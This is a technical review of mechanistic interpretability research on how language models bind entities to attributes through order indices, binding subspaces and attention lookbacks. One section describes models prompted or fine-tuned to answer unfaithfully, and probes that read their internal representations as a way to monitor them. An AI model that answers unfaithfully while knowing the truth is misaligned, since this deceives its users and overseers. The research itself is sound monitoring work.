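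Dai and colleagues measured the effect by how much an object's logit changed. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Each object's logit rose most when the number of steps roughly matched its place in the list. For the fifth object, the peak rise in Llama2-7B was about 5, which multiplies its odds against a word with an unchanged logit by about 150. After three steps, the fourth object was the most common answer. In Float-7B, a version of the model fine-tuned on code, the fifth object's peak rise was about 10. Dai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on code made the model more sensitive to the order direction, which might help explain why it is better at this task. But they set α to 5 for Float-7B and to 3 for Llama2-7B, so the larger effect may come from the larger α.

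### Separating order from token position and from binding

In an ordinary list, boxes mentioned later also have higher token positions, so a direction that seems to encode order of mention could instead encode token position. Dai and colleagues tested this in three ways.

Two experiments tested whether the activations encode order of mention or token position. The first put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list, which raises every token position but leaves the order unchanged. An activation's value along the first PCA direction correlated strongly with order and almost not at all with the length of the filler. The second experiment repeated a dummy clause before the box of interest, to compare boxes with the same token position but different order indices. The activations still lined up by order.

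The third control is the most convincing because it includes an intervention. The researchers inserted interjections ("ah, ah, ...") between the first and second boxes. If a step along the direction meant moving a certain number of tokens further on, one step from the first box would now point to an interjection, and the model should not name the second box's content, but it still did so much as before.

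In another control, the researchers separated order from binding by rewriting the contexts so that the objects were no longer in the boxes, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". Apple and Box E are still the first object and the first box, but nothing links them. The values along the order direction were still strongly correlated for these pairs, only slightly less than when the object was in the box. So the direction mostly encodes order, whether or not the text relates the two items. A model can use a matching index to choose which object to retrieve for Box E, but it would need other information to work out that the apple is not in the box.

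All these edits were to the question, whereas Feng and Steinhardt edited the context. Together, the studies show that changing the tag in either place redirects the answer. Neither explains how the network computes an order index.

### Which order counts

In the box prompts, the second box is also the second object and is in the second clause, so "second" could refer to any of these. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) separates them with contexts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person mentioned but the subject of the second fact.

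Zhou averaged the activation at the last token of the question over many contexts to make a template for each place in a list of facts. He then checked which template was closest to the activation for a question about someone like Carol. The activation was closer to the template for her fact's place among the facts than to the one for her name's place among the names in 99.2% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, and in 96.2% in both Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The index at the last token therefore counts facts, which this report calls entity groups, rather than names.

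Zhou also averaged the change in the activation when the question switches from one fact to another, then added this average to the activation for questions about new lists of four facts. In a list that begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", adding the average change from the first fact to the second should make the model answer a question about Petra with "amaranth".

| Edit at the last token | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
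|---|---|---|---|
| Add the averaged vector | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Replace the whole activation with one from another context | 80.9% | 72.0% | 51.3% |
| Replace it with this context's own activation for the other question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Add a random vector of the same length | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% |

Each figure is the share of complete answers that name the intended fact's content. In the second row, the replacement comes from a prompt with different names and foods, so it cannot supply the answer, and the model has to get it from the list in its own prompt. The Qwen result strongly supports an order index shared across contexts. The Llama result is much weaker support, since the averaged vector fails in nearly two thirds of cases, while the context's own activation works in over 90%. Either Llama's order index varies with the context, or it shares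 the activation with other information that the average does not capture.

Zhou used lists in which a fact can have two subjects to compare a vector chosen by the order of the facts with one chosen by the order of the names. In Qwen, the vector chosen by fact order produced the intended answer in 65.3% of cases, and the one chosen by name order produced it in none.

### Finding matching tags from second derivatives

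Averaged differences show how to turn the first tag into the second, but not how the network matches the tag on a name to the tag on a country. Feng and colleagues supposed that a matrix H measures this match. If b_E(k) is the tag component of the k-th entity's activation and b_A(m) is that of the m-th attribute's, then b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(m) should be large only when k = m.

They estimated H for Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, from contexts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." The procedure first erases the binding and then looks for changes that restore it:

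1. Add half the averaged difference to the first name's activation and subtract half from the second's, so that both tags move to the midpoint. Do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where, and it gives the correct country a probability of about 0.5.
2. Add a small vector x to the first name and subtract it from the second. Add a small vector y to the first country and subtract it from the second.
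3. Measure F(x, y), the average probability of the correct country over the questions about John and Mary.

Changing only the names cannot help, because the two countries still have identical tags. Changing only the countries fails for the same reason. F rises above 0.5 only if x and y match, so close to the erased state it should behave like 0.5 plus a multiple of xᵀHy. The first derivatives of such a function are zero at that point, and the mixed second derivatives give H:

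Hᵢⱼ ∝ ∂²F / ∂xᵢ∂yⱼ

Each entry of the matrix H measures how much a change along direction i in the names increases the effect of a change along direction j in the countries. The researchers then used a singular value decomposition, H = USVᵀ, to rank pairs of directions by how strongly they interact. They took the top 50 of the 5,120 dimensions as the binding subspace.

The second-derivative method does not need examples of the tags it looks for, which gave it an advantage over distributed alignment search. Both methods used contexts with two people, and Feng and colleagues then tested the resulting subspaces on contexts with three. Exchanging the second and third people's coordinates in the second-derivative subspace exchanged their countries. The subspace from distributed alignment search worked for the first two people but not for the second and third, and random subspaces of every size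 failed.

### Reading propositions out of the activations

Feng and colleagues used the binding subspace to build propositional probes, which turn the model's activations on a context into statements such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy) without asking the model any questions. Each of their contexts gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, for a total of six propositions.

The first stage detects words. For each of four categories (names, countries, occupations and foods), a linear probe checks the activation at every token in layer 20. It compares the activation with one direction per word in the category and returns the best match, or nothing if no match exceeds a threshold. The second stage binds them. For every country, occupation or food, the algorithm picks the name whose activation is most similar to it in the binding subspace, using

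d(s, t) = zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ zₜ

where zₛ and zₜ are the activations at the two tokens in layer 15, and U and S keep only the top 50 dimensions. The category of the word supplies the relation, so a country always yields LivesIn.

The researchers trained the probes on simple templates, then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly. They scored both methods by the share of contexts with all six propositions right, and by the overlap between the predicted and true sets of propositions (the number in both divided by the number in either).

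| Context | Asking the model: all six right | Overlap | Probes: all six right | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Story | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Template, told to answer the opposite | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Story, told to answer the opposite | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story, told to answer the opposite | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
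| Spanish story, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

On ordinary text, asking the model works as well as the probes or better. But the probes depend heavily on the binding subspace. Replacing it with a random subspace of the same size reduced the overlap on templates from 0.99 to 0.33. Guessing would give about the same overlap, since a probe that attaches three of six words to the right person shares three propositions with the truth out of nine in total.

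The last four rows test cases where the model's answers do not reflect the context. In three of them, the prompt begins with "Always answer the opposite." The model rarely got all six propositions right, although its overlap of about 0.5 means it got roughly four of the six right. The probes' results barely changed. In the last row, the researchers had fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish text. It never gave a right answer, while the probes still had an overlap of 0.68, down from 0.78 before fine-tuning. The share of contexts in which the probes got all six propositions right fell from 0.26 to 0.09, so the training did disturb the activations that the probes read.

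Feng and colleagues take these results to mean that a model can represent its input faithfully and then answer unfaithfully, which would make such probes useful for monitoring. The evidence supports this for the cases they tested, but these are favourable cases, because a model that has to avoid the right answer may need to work it out first. Their third test suggests that a model can also misrepresent the context to begin with, which would be more worrying. The context stated the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female occupations. The probes were more accurate when the genders fitted the stereotype, though the gap was smaller than for the model's own answers. Bias therefore seems to affect how the model binds the words as well as how it answers.

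### When attributes come in a different order from their entities

In Feng and Steinhardt's prompts, order and meaning always agree, but an appendix to the propositional probes study includes contexts in which they disagree. One set introduces two friends, Alice and Bob, and continues: "The latter lives in Germany. The former lives in France." If the binding subspace encodes only the order of names and of countries, the probes should pair Alice with Germany and Bob with France, and never get both right. If it encodes who lives where, they should get both right in nearly all the contexts. Assigning each country to a random name would get both right in 25% of them.

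The probes got 44% of the contexts right, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the subspace captures both order and meaning. In 78% of the errors, the probes attached both countries to the same person, so they paired everything by order in at most about one context in eight. When they had to assign the two countries to different people, accuracy rose to 76%. Order therefore biases the probes toward wrong pairings, but meaning usually outweighs it.

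The probes handled other unusual orders well, including "Alice and Bob live in France and Germany respectively" and "Alice lives in France. Germany is where Bob lives." They did no worse when a long phrase separated a name from its country, which is further evidence that the identifiers don't encode token position.

Plots of similarity in the binding subspace suggest that the model may combine order and meaning. After "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy", a clause about "the latter" had tags like Laura's and a clause about "the former" had tags like Greg's, whichever clause came first. One possible explanation is that the model gives each person an order index at first mention, then uses meaning to pass that index on to whatever the text says about that person. However, the plots cover only a few contexts, and when there were three people, they did not clearly separate the second from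 the third.

### A grid of entities and relations

In the examples so far, each person has had at most one attribute of each kind. Suppose Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Both cities are attributes of Jose, so the model cannot use an index for Jose alone to pick out the city where he lives.

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on contexts of this kind. Each context has three entities and four relations, such as birthplace, current home, a city the person loves and a city the person dislikes, for a total of twelve attributes. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the facts as short stories, 1,000 for each of five domains, including cities, jobs and products.

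The researchers gave every attribute two numbers, an entity index and a relation index, based on the order in which the story introduces the entities and relations. Berlin might be [2, 2], for the second person and the second relation. They used partial least squares regression, which finds a few directions in the activations that vary together with these numbers. At layer 15, two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly, while regressions on random labels failed. Plotted along the top two directions, the attributes form a rough grid, with entity index varying along one direction and relation index along the other.

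Regression alone cannot show that the model uses the grid. *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, a blog post by jackransome, gives an example from preliminary work on Qwen3-14B. Linear probes predicted a name's order index from its activation with 98% accuracy, but swapping the activation components along the probes' three main directions between names never changed the model's answers. Swapping the components in a three-dimensional subspace trained to change the answers did so in 86% of cases.

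### Testing the grid by moving activations

Dai and colleagues ran three kinds of intervention. For most of them, they asked questions by example, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, so the answer is Berlin. They chose this format because a question that repeated the words of the context, such as "Jose is now living in", might let the model find the matching phrase and copy the next word.

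In the first intervention, they sampled 10,000 points across the plane of the top two directions. In each of 50 contexts, they shifted the activation of every attribute according to each point, asked the question to which that attribute was the answer, and recorded its logit. The resulting map divides into cells, one for each pair of indices. Inside a cell, the attribute with those indices has the highest logit, which falls off smoothly towards the edges. Some domains lack a cell or two. The researchers attribute this partly to the use of only two dimensions, since the logit curves of the missing attributes overlap with those of their neighbours. (They also report a scaling factor of −0.4, which according to their formula would push an activation away from the sampled point. Distances on the map are therefore hard to interpret.)

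The sweep shows the activation locations from which the model can still retrieve an attribute, but it does not show that moving an attribute into another cell makes it the answer to that cell's question.

In the second intervention, a control, the researchers took each attribute's component in the grid subspace and added a multiple of it back, either along the same directions or along random ones. As the multiple grew, accuracy fell sharply for the grid directions and hardly changed for the random ones, so the model depends on the grid directions. But damaging any directions that matter for the answer would lower accuracy, so this control is only weak evidence of what the grid directions encode.

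The steering tests are more specific because they predict which wrong answer should appear. Suppose a table comes from Australia, and a brush was manufactured in China and designed in France. The question gives "table, Australia" as its example and asks about the brush, so the answer is China. The researchers changed the relation index in the question's "Australia" from 1 to 2, using an averaged difference within the grid subspace, and the answer changed from China to France. They made similar changes to the entity index at the question's entity, and to either index at the last token. In both models and all five domains, the original answer's logit fell and the predicted answer's logit rose.

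This is the best evidence that the model uses the two indices as coordinates. The model seems to take the relation from the example and the entity from the question, and combine them at the last token. However, Dai and colleagues report average logits rather than the share of answers that changed, so it is unclear how reliable the steering is. They also used a search to tune the steering strength.

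### Relations with similar meanings

If the relation index encoded only order, the third relation in a story would have the same index whatever it meant. The researchers tested this with stories about jobs in which some of the four relations are near-synonyms. In one pattern, the first two relations are near-synonyms ("works as" and "serves as"), and so are the last two ("hates being" and "dislikes being"). In a second pattern, only the first relation differs in meaning from the rest, and in a third, only the last one does.

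In each pattern, attributes with similar relations had similar activations in the grid subspace, and a random subspace showed this much less clearly. Closeness in order alone cannot explain the similarity, because the second relation groups with the first in one pattern and with the third in another. So the second coordinate depends partly on what the relation means.

Another test supports this. The researchers kept the first entity's attributes in their original order and shuffled those of the second and third. A regression trained on the shuffled stories still predicted the indices in the original ones, and one trained on the original stories predicted those in the shuffled ones, with an R² of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect prediction). So the city a person lives in keeps roughly the same relation index even when the story mentions it later than usual.

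The evidence that different domains share one grid is weaker. A regression trained on one domain often predicted the indices poorly in another. Dai and colleagues improved the predictions by adding the average difference between the two domains, but they calculated a separate difference for each cell, so choosing the right one requires knowing the indices that the regression is supposed to predict. They acknowledge that these differences may contain some index information, and in some cases the differences alone predicted the indices better than the activations did.

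### Does the grid replace the single tag?

The grid refines the earlier account of entities. When a context contains only one relation, the relation index is constant and the grid reduces to a line, much like the order direction from the box prompts. The entity index then serves as the binding ID. The propositional probes needed only the entity index, because each relation in their contexts had its own category of answer.

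When an entity has several relations of the same kind, one tag per entity is not enough. Feng and Steinhardt hypothesize that only the word and the tag in an attribute's activation affect the answer. If Jose is linked to two cities by different relations, this holds only if the tag includes the relation. Giving each entity-relation pair its own unrelated tag would also fit the hypothesis, but it would not explain why pairs that share an entity or a relation are systematically related, or why changing one index leaves the other in place. The entity index is close to an abstract label, while the relation index is more like a column heading in a table, which has a meaning of its own.

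Dai and colleagues gave every attribute its own combination of entity and relation, so they also didn't test a grid cell that holds two items. This can happen when a box holds several objects, all under the relation "is in". In a shorter 2025 version of the study of boxes, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui put the first, third and sixth of seven objects in the same box. Predicting all three objects' places in the order from the box's activation took more than 20 directions, far more than when each box held one object.

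## How attention retrieves the bound answer

An order index at "Joe" and "jam" helps only if the network can use it to retrieve "jam" when asked about Joe. Only attention moves information between tokens, so some attention heads must compare Joe's index with the indices in the context and copy the word stored with the matching one. Researchers have traced parts of this process in short sums with variables, in lists of boxes and in stories about what people believe.

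### One question, followed token by token

Suppose the prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam. What does Joe love? Answer:". The experiments below mostly support this account:

1. While the model processes the context, the activation at "jam" comes to hold the index "second" alongside the word itself.
2. At "Joe" in the question, a head attends to the earlier "Joe" and copies its index.
3. At the last token, the colon, another head attends to "Joe" in the question and copies the index again. The colon's activation now holds "second" but not yet "jam".
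4. In a later layer, a head at the colon forms a query from "second". The key at "jam" matches it, so the head attends there and copies "jam" to the colon, and the model outputs it.

In steps 2 and 3, heads copy the index. In step 4, they use the index to find the word, and copy the word. This would explain why editing the tag on either the entity or the attribute redirects the answer. An edit at the first "Joe" changes what a head copies in step 2, and an edit at "jam" changes the key in step 4.

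### Finding the components that fetch a value

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) looked for the components of LLaMA-13B that do the final copying. Their prompts give values to x and y and end with an expression such as x + y. The researchers supposed that some components copy the value of x to the last token, where later layers do the arithmetic.

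The candidates were all 1,640 attention heads and MLPs. (An MLP is the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately.) Trying every combination is impossible, so the researchers learned a mask. Each component gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and its output v at the last token becomes

w·v + (1 − w)·v′

where v′ is its output on a counterfactual prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the weights until the swap has the desired effects, with a penalty for replacing many components. The researchers then round each weight to 0 or 1.

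They specified what the swap should do in two cases. If the counterfactual prompt has a different value for x, the model should give the counterfactual answer. If the prompt has a different operation, such as minus instead of plus, the answer should stay the same. The second requirement rules out components that carry the finished result, because swapping those would change the answer in both cases.

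| Requirements used in the search | Answer follows x | Answer ignores the operation | Follows x, multiplication | Ignores the operation, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No components replaced | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| Follow x only | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| Both requirements | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

Each search selected ten components. The search with only the first requirement selected ten MLPs, most of them in layer 27 or later, which probably write the result of the sum. The search with both requirements selected nine heads in layers 11 to 19 and one MLP. That search used only addition and subtraction, so these components' success on multiplication is good evidence that they carry the value of x rather than something specific to one operation.

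Davies and colleagues used only 90 examples for the search and 90 for evaluation, and they scored just the first digit of each answer. Because the swapped outputs already contain the value of x, the test also cannot show whether the heads found it by the variable's name, by its place in the prompt or in some other way.

### Four groups of heads in the box task

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the route further back. They prompted Llama-7B with seven-box lists like those in the order-direction experiments. In one, the apple is in Box F and the question is about that box. The object comes before its box, so the activation at "apple" cannot contain the letter F. An attention head must therefore locate the apple by some other label.

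The researchers used path patching, which replaces only what one component contributes to another, instead of everything that it contributes to the network. The replacement comes from a prompt with different boxes, objects and question. They scored each path by the relative change in the probability of the correct object:

(p_patched − p_original) / p_original

They first found the heads that most affected the output directly, then the heads that most affected those, and so on back towards the context. This gave 90 heads, and they removed those that contributed less than 1% to performance. The remaining 72 form four groups, listed here in the order in which information passes through them:

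| Group | Heads | Token where they act | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | Box label in the context | Collect information from their own clause |
| Position detectors | 20 | Box label in the question | Find the position of the correct object |
| Position transmitters | 7 | Last token | Bring that position to the last token |
| Value fetchers | 40 | Last token | Attend to the object and copy it |

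The first three groups pass information on through values, and the transmitters then shape the value fetchers' queries, as in the four steps above.

To measure how much of the model's performance the circuit recovers, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average, but left all the MLPs intact. Accuracy was 0.66, the same as for the whole model, whereas random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. (Guessing among the seven objects would give 0.14.) The circuit is therefore sufficient when combined with the MLPs. Removing the position transmitters reduced accuracy to 0.02 in the circuit but only to 0.23 in the full model. Removing the value fetchers reduced it to zero in the circuit and 0.19 in the full model. Other heads therefore seem to perform some of the same functions, perhaps only when the usual ones are missing. Removing the structure readers from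 the full model reduced accuracy only to 0.58, and their exact function remains unclear.

Blocking attention gave a consistent picture. The last token needed information from the box label in the question in early layers, and from the correct object in later ones. Blocking a random position did no harm. (Gur-Arieh and colleagues also block attention, in longer lists.)

### What the heads pass along

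A head that affects the answer could be carrying the object, the box's letter or the object's position. Prakash and colleagues distinguished these using counterfactual prompts and the mask method of Davies and colleagues. For example, the original prompt might put a document, a pot and a cross in Boxes X, Y and Z, with a question about Box X. If the counterfactual question is about the third box in its own list, swapping in activations from heads that carry position should change the answer to "cross". If the counterfactual question is about Box Y, swapping in activations from heads that carry the letter should change the answer to "pot". Activations from heads that carry the object itself should change the answer to a word from the counterfactual list.

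All 40 value fetchers carried the object. Position was the main content of the other two groups with a clear function, and the mask selected 14 of the 20 detectors and 5 of the 7 transmitters for it. The researchers then changed the counterfactual prompts to find out what kind of position the transmitters carry:

| Change to the counterfactual prompt | Share of swaps that gave the predicted object |
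|---|---|
| No commas between clauses | 0.38 |
| Extra words between the object and its box | 0.38 |
| Introductory text before the list | 0.35 |
| Extra clause after the list | 0.31 |
| Extra clause before the list, left out of the count | 0.25 |
| Three more boxes mentioned before the relevant clause | 0.20 |
| Clause says the object is not in the box | 0.18 |
| Prediction is one place too late in the list | 0.16 |

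Introductory text shifts every token position but doesn't reduce accuracy much, while an extra clause at the start reduces it more. This fits an index that counts clauses from the start of the list. Accuracy drops when a clause denies that the object is in the box, which suggests that the signal also depends on meaning.

But even the best swap in the table succeeds only 38% of the time. The model's own accuracy of 0.66 limits how well any swap can do, and these swaps change only some of the transmitters. Even so, the position in these heads is at most part of what determines the answer when there are seven boxes.

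### What fine-tuning changes

The same study compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was trained further on conversations, Goat-7B on arithmetic with a method that adjusts few parameters, and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic with ordinary fine-tuning. FLoat-7B is the model called Float-7B in the order-direction experiments, so the extra training there was also on arithmetic, not code. The researchers tested the 72 heads they had found in Llama-7B in each of the other models.

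| Model | Whole model | Only the 72 heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Training on arithmetic improved box tracking by 16 percentage points, although the training data contained no boxes. The original circuit accounts for most of the improved performance. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, each circuit had 175 heads in the same four groups with the same functions. They describe these larger circuits as roughly supersets of the original, although each contains only 54 of the original's 72 places in these groups.

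Goat-7B's circuit also works in the base model, Llama-7B, which scored 0.77 with only those 175 heads active and 0.66 with all its heads. Some heads outside the circuit apparently make the right answer less likely, and fine-tuning may help partly by reducing their influence.

To find where the improvement occurs, the researchers gave Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model the same prompt, then replaced the output of one group of attention heads in Llama-7B with that group's output in the fine-tuned model. Replacing the value fetchers' output raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Replacing the position transmitters' output also raised its accuracy substantially.

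These swaps show that the models encode the information in compatible ways, which supports the claim that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. They are weaker evidence about which step improved. The value fetchers' output contains the fine-tuned model's answer, so copying it into Llama-7B should help whichever step improved. The transmitter result is more informative about the step, because Llama-7B still has to use its own value fetchers to turn the better position signal into an object.

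### Pointers, addresses and payloads

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a general form of this retrieval, called a lookback. Attention heads first copy a piece of reference information, such as an order index, to an earlier token, where it is the address, and to a later token, where it is the pointer. The pointer forms a query and the address forms a key. When they match, attention copies to the later token the payload, which is whatever else the earlier token stores. In the Joe example, "second" at the colon is the pointer, "second" at "jam" is the address, and the word "jam" is the payload.

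The design suits a network that processes a text before the question. The network can store each fact with an address that a later pointer can match, without information about which facts the question will require.

Each story in the study has two people, two containers and two drinks. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must answer what Bob or Carla believes one of the containers holds. Under the instructions, people know only about actions they perform or observe, so the right answer about Bob and the cup is "unknown".

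The researchers propose that the model gives each person, container and drink an order index, and then answers in two lookbacks:

- In the binding lookback, the pointer consists of the indices of the person and the container in the question. The activation at each drink holds the matching address, and the payload is the drink's own index.
- In the answer lookback, the drink's index is the pointer, and the payload is the drink's name.

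The experiments mainly used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and each ran on 80 pairs of prompts. In the first four rows below, the original question is about Carla's cup, so the answer is coffee. In the last three, the original question is about a container that the person did not see being filled.

| Activations replaced | Counterfactual prompt | Predicted change | Layers where it occurs |
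|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | People and containers in reverse order, new drinks (answer: tea) | coffee to beer | 34–52 |
| Last token | Same | coffee to tea | after 56 |
| Both drinks | The two sentences of the story exchanged | coffee to beer | 33–38 |
| People and containers, with the drinks frozen | People and containers in reverse order, new drinks | coffee to beer | 20–34 |
| Sentences about who can see whom | The person can see the action | unknown to the drink | 10–23 |
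| Question and answer tokens | Same | unknown to the drink | after 31 |
| Both of these | Same | unknown to the drink | from 10 |

The first two rows isolate the answer lookback. In the counterfactual story, Carla comes first and her drink is tea. If the last token's activation contained the finished answer, copying it should produce "tea". After layer 56, it did so in all 80 cases, an IIA of 1.00. Between layers 34 and 52, the same swap produced "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the answer to neither prompt. If the activation had carried only Carla's name, the answer would have stayed "coffee". The "beer" result is therefore strong evidence that these layers hold an order index, which the model turns into a word between layers 52 and 56. The swaps also worked when the researchers replaced only a small subspace of the activation.

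### Two copies from one source

The third row tests the binding lookback's address. Exchanging the story's two sentences makes Bob the second person, the bottle the second container and beer the second drink. The researchers copied the activation at each drink in this version to the same word in the original story. The word "beer" then had the address of the second person and container, and the question about Carla retrieved it. This is much like Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of tags, but it also shows at which layers the tags are in place.

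The fourth row tests the claim that the pointer and address are copies of one source. Replacing the activations at the people and containers reverses their indices. If the drinks' activations are frozen, the addresses keep the old indices while the pointer takes the new one, so the model retrieves the wrong drink. If they are not frozen, the model should recompute both copies from the altered source, so they should match again and the answer should not change. IIA was low in that case, as expected. A larger disturbance is rarely expected to leave the answer unchanged, so this result is hard to explain without two copies.

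Prakash and colleagues also changed a person's index without changing the container's. When the question paired a person with the other person's container, this changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. The two indices are therefore partly separate, and both must match for the model to name a drink.

The drink's own index is harder to separate from those of the person and container, because the first drink belongs to the first person and the first container in every story, and swapping activations at the drinks replaces address and payload together. The last token could hold the index of the whole entity group and use it to retrieve the drink. Zhou's evidence that the last token's index counts facts rather than names would fit this simpler explanation.

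### Adding who can see whom

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model should answer that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this case with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. The sentence about what Bob can see is given a visibility ID. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the question's tokens as a pointer, which the model uses to retrieve information about Carla.

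The counterfactual prompt for this test differs in whether the person can see the action. Replacing the visibility sentence works up to layer 23, replacing the question and answer tokens works after layer 31, and replacing both works throughout (last three rows of the table). According to the researchers, neither replacement works alone between those layers because it changes only one copy of the ID, so the pointer and address no longer match.

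This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the answer lookback. A gap could also appear if several heads moved the information gradually between layers 24 and 31, so that neither place held enough of it alone. In that case, replacing both places would also succeed.

The payload is also uncertain. The model made more errors when the researchers blocked attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences about the observed person. The researchers speculate that the payload is that person's order index. With only two people, however, "Carla" and "the other person" always refer to the same person.

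### What such short stories leave out

All three lookbacks also appeared in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, although the researchers replaced only whole vectors in those models. They chose models that could do the task and examples that the models answered correctly, so the results describe successful retrieval and do not explain errors. For comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 72% of the time without visibility sentences and 31% with them.

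Every item in these stories is either first or last, as in Feng and Steinhardt's two-pair prompts. When the researchers used three people, containers and drinks without visibility sentences, all three models still succeeded, and the binding and answer lookbacks reappeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. No model reliably handled three people with visibility sentences. The questions always ask for the drink, which comes last in its clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that earlier evidence for retrieval by position came either from such short lists or, with seven groups, from swaps that predicted the model's behaviour poorly.

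BigToM, an existing benchmark of stories about beliefs, partly tests whether these findings hold in less uniform text. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the pointer to the answer appeared at layers 33 to 51 and the answer word after layer 59, close to the ranges in the simpler stories. But the subspaces that held this information differed considerably between the two datasets. The model seems to follow the same steps in both but store the index in different formats, which limits how far we can generalize from Feng and Steinhardt's successful transfers between simple templates.

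### Editing queries and keys directly

In the experiments so far, researchers replaced activations and inferred from the model's answer that a query matched a key. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, directly edited the queries and keys in a group of heads that select where to retrieve from. Their prompts list three boxes and then describe a swap of the contents of two.

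Like Feng and Steinhardt, they used averaged difference vectors, but they computed them from the heads' queries at the last token and from the keys at boxes and objects. If the heads compare IDs, changing the query should redirect attention, and so should swapping the IDs in the keys. Changing both the query and the original target's keys should restore the match.

The researchers measured the change in the log ratio of attention to the new target to attention to the old one. They also counted how often the ID that received the most attention changed.

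| Edit | Gemma-2-9B: log ratio | Gemma-2-9B: target changed | Llama-3.1-8B: log ratio | Llama-3.1-8B: target changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.66 | 47% | 0.18 | 6% |
| Keys | 2.08 | 31% | 1.20 | 36% |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | 12% | 0.98 | 27% |
| Random direction | −0.28 | 6% | 0.17 | 12% |

In Gemma-2-9B, the query edit multiplied the attention ratio by about 14, and the combined edit cancelled the effect, as it should if the heads match IDs, but the main target changed in fewer than half the cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the query did no more than a random change, and the combined edit did not cancel the effect. A smaller Llama model behaved similarly, while Gemma-3-12B showed the expected pattern only weakly. Direct evidence of matching is clear in one of the four models. Oh and Demberg note that averaged differences would miss an ID that the heads encode in a more complex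 way, so the failures in Llama do not rule out matching.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, used a method that does not assume a single vector for each change of ID. For a head with query q and key k, they averaged the matrix qkᵀ over pairs that match in some respect, and subtracted the average over pairs that do not:

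ΔC = average of qkᵀ (match) − average of qkᵀ (no match)

A singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the query and key directions that respond to the match. This resembles the matrix H that Feng and colleagues estimated for the whole network, but applies to one head at a time.

The prompts list nine items and their boxes, with a question about which box holds one of the items, such as the jam. In Llama 3.1-8B, nine heads attended to the correct box often enough to study. Lee and colleagues tested for a match on order by comparing the box at the queried item's place in the list with boxes at other places. They tested for a match on the item's name by comparing the same box in two prompts, one with the jam in that box and the other with a pen. The order match usually took up two or three dimensions, and the name match took up nine or ten.

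Exchanging either the order components or the name components of two boxes' keys moved some attention from the correct box to the other one. Exchanging both moved most of the attention, while exchanging random subspaces had almost no effect. These heads therefore use the name in the question as well as its order index, whereas in the lookback account this step uses only order.

An attention score is linear in the query, so the researchers could also split it exactly into a part from order, a part from the name and a remainder. In one example prompt, the name contributed more than order, each gave some weight to a wrong box, and part of the score came from neither.

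## What happens as the number of entities grows

In lists of nine boxes, Lee and colleagues found attention heads that match both the name in the question and its order index. But the clearest evidence for retrieval by order comes from prompts with two to four entity groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number of groups, n, from 3 to 20 to test whether a mechanism that works in short lists also works in long ones.

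Their study appeared in October 2025 and then at ICLR 2026. It covers nine instruction-tuned models from three families: Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (3, 7, 32 and 72 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion). It tested all nine models on two tasks, and Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on eight more. One task puts objects in boxes, so each group has two members, while groups in the other nine tasks have three. In the music task, for example, each clause links a person, a style and an instrument, as in "Mary performed pop music on the guitar." The question names two members and asks for the third, such as "What music did Mary play on the guitar?" The answer can come first, second or last in its group, and its position affects how the models find it.

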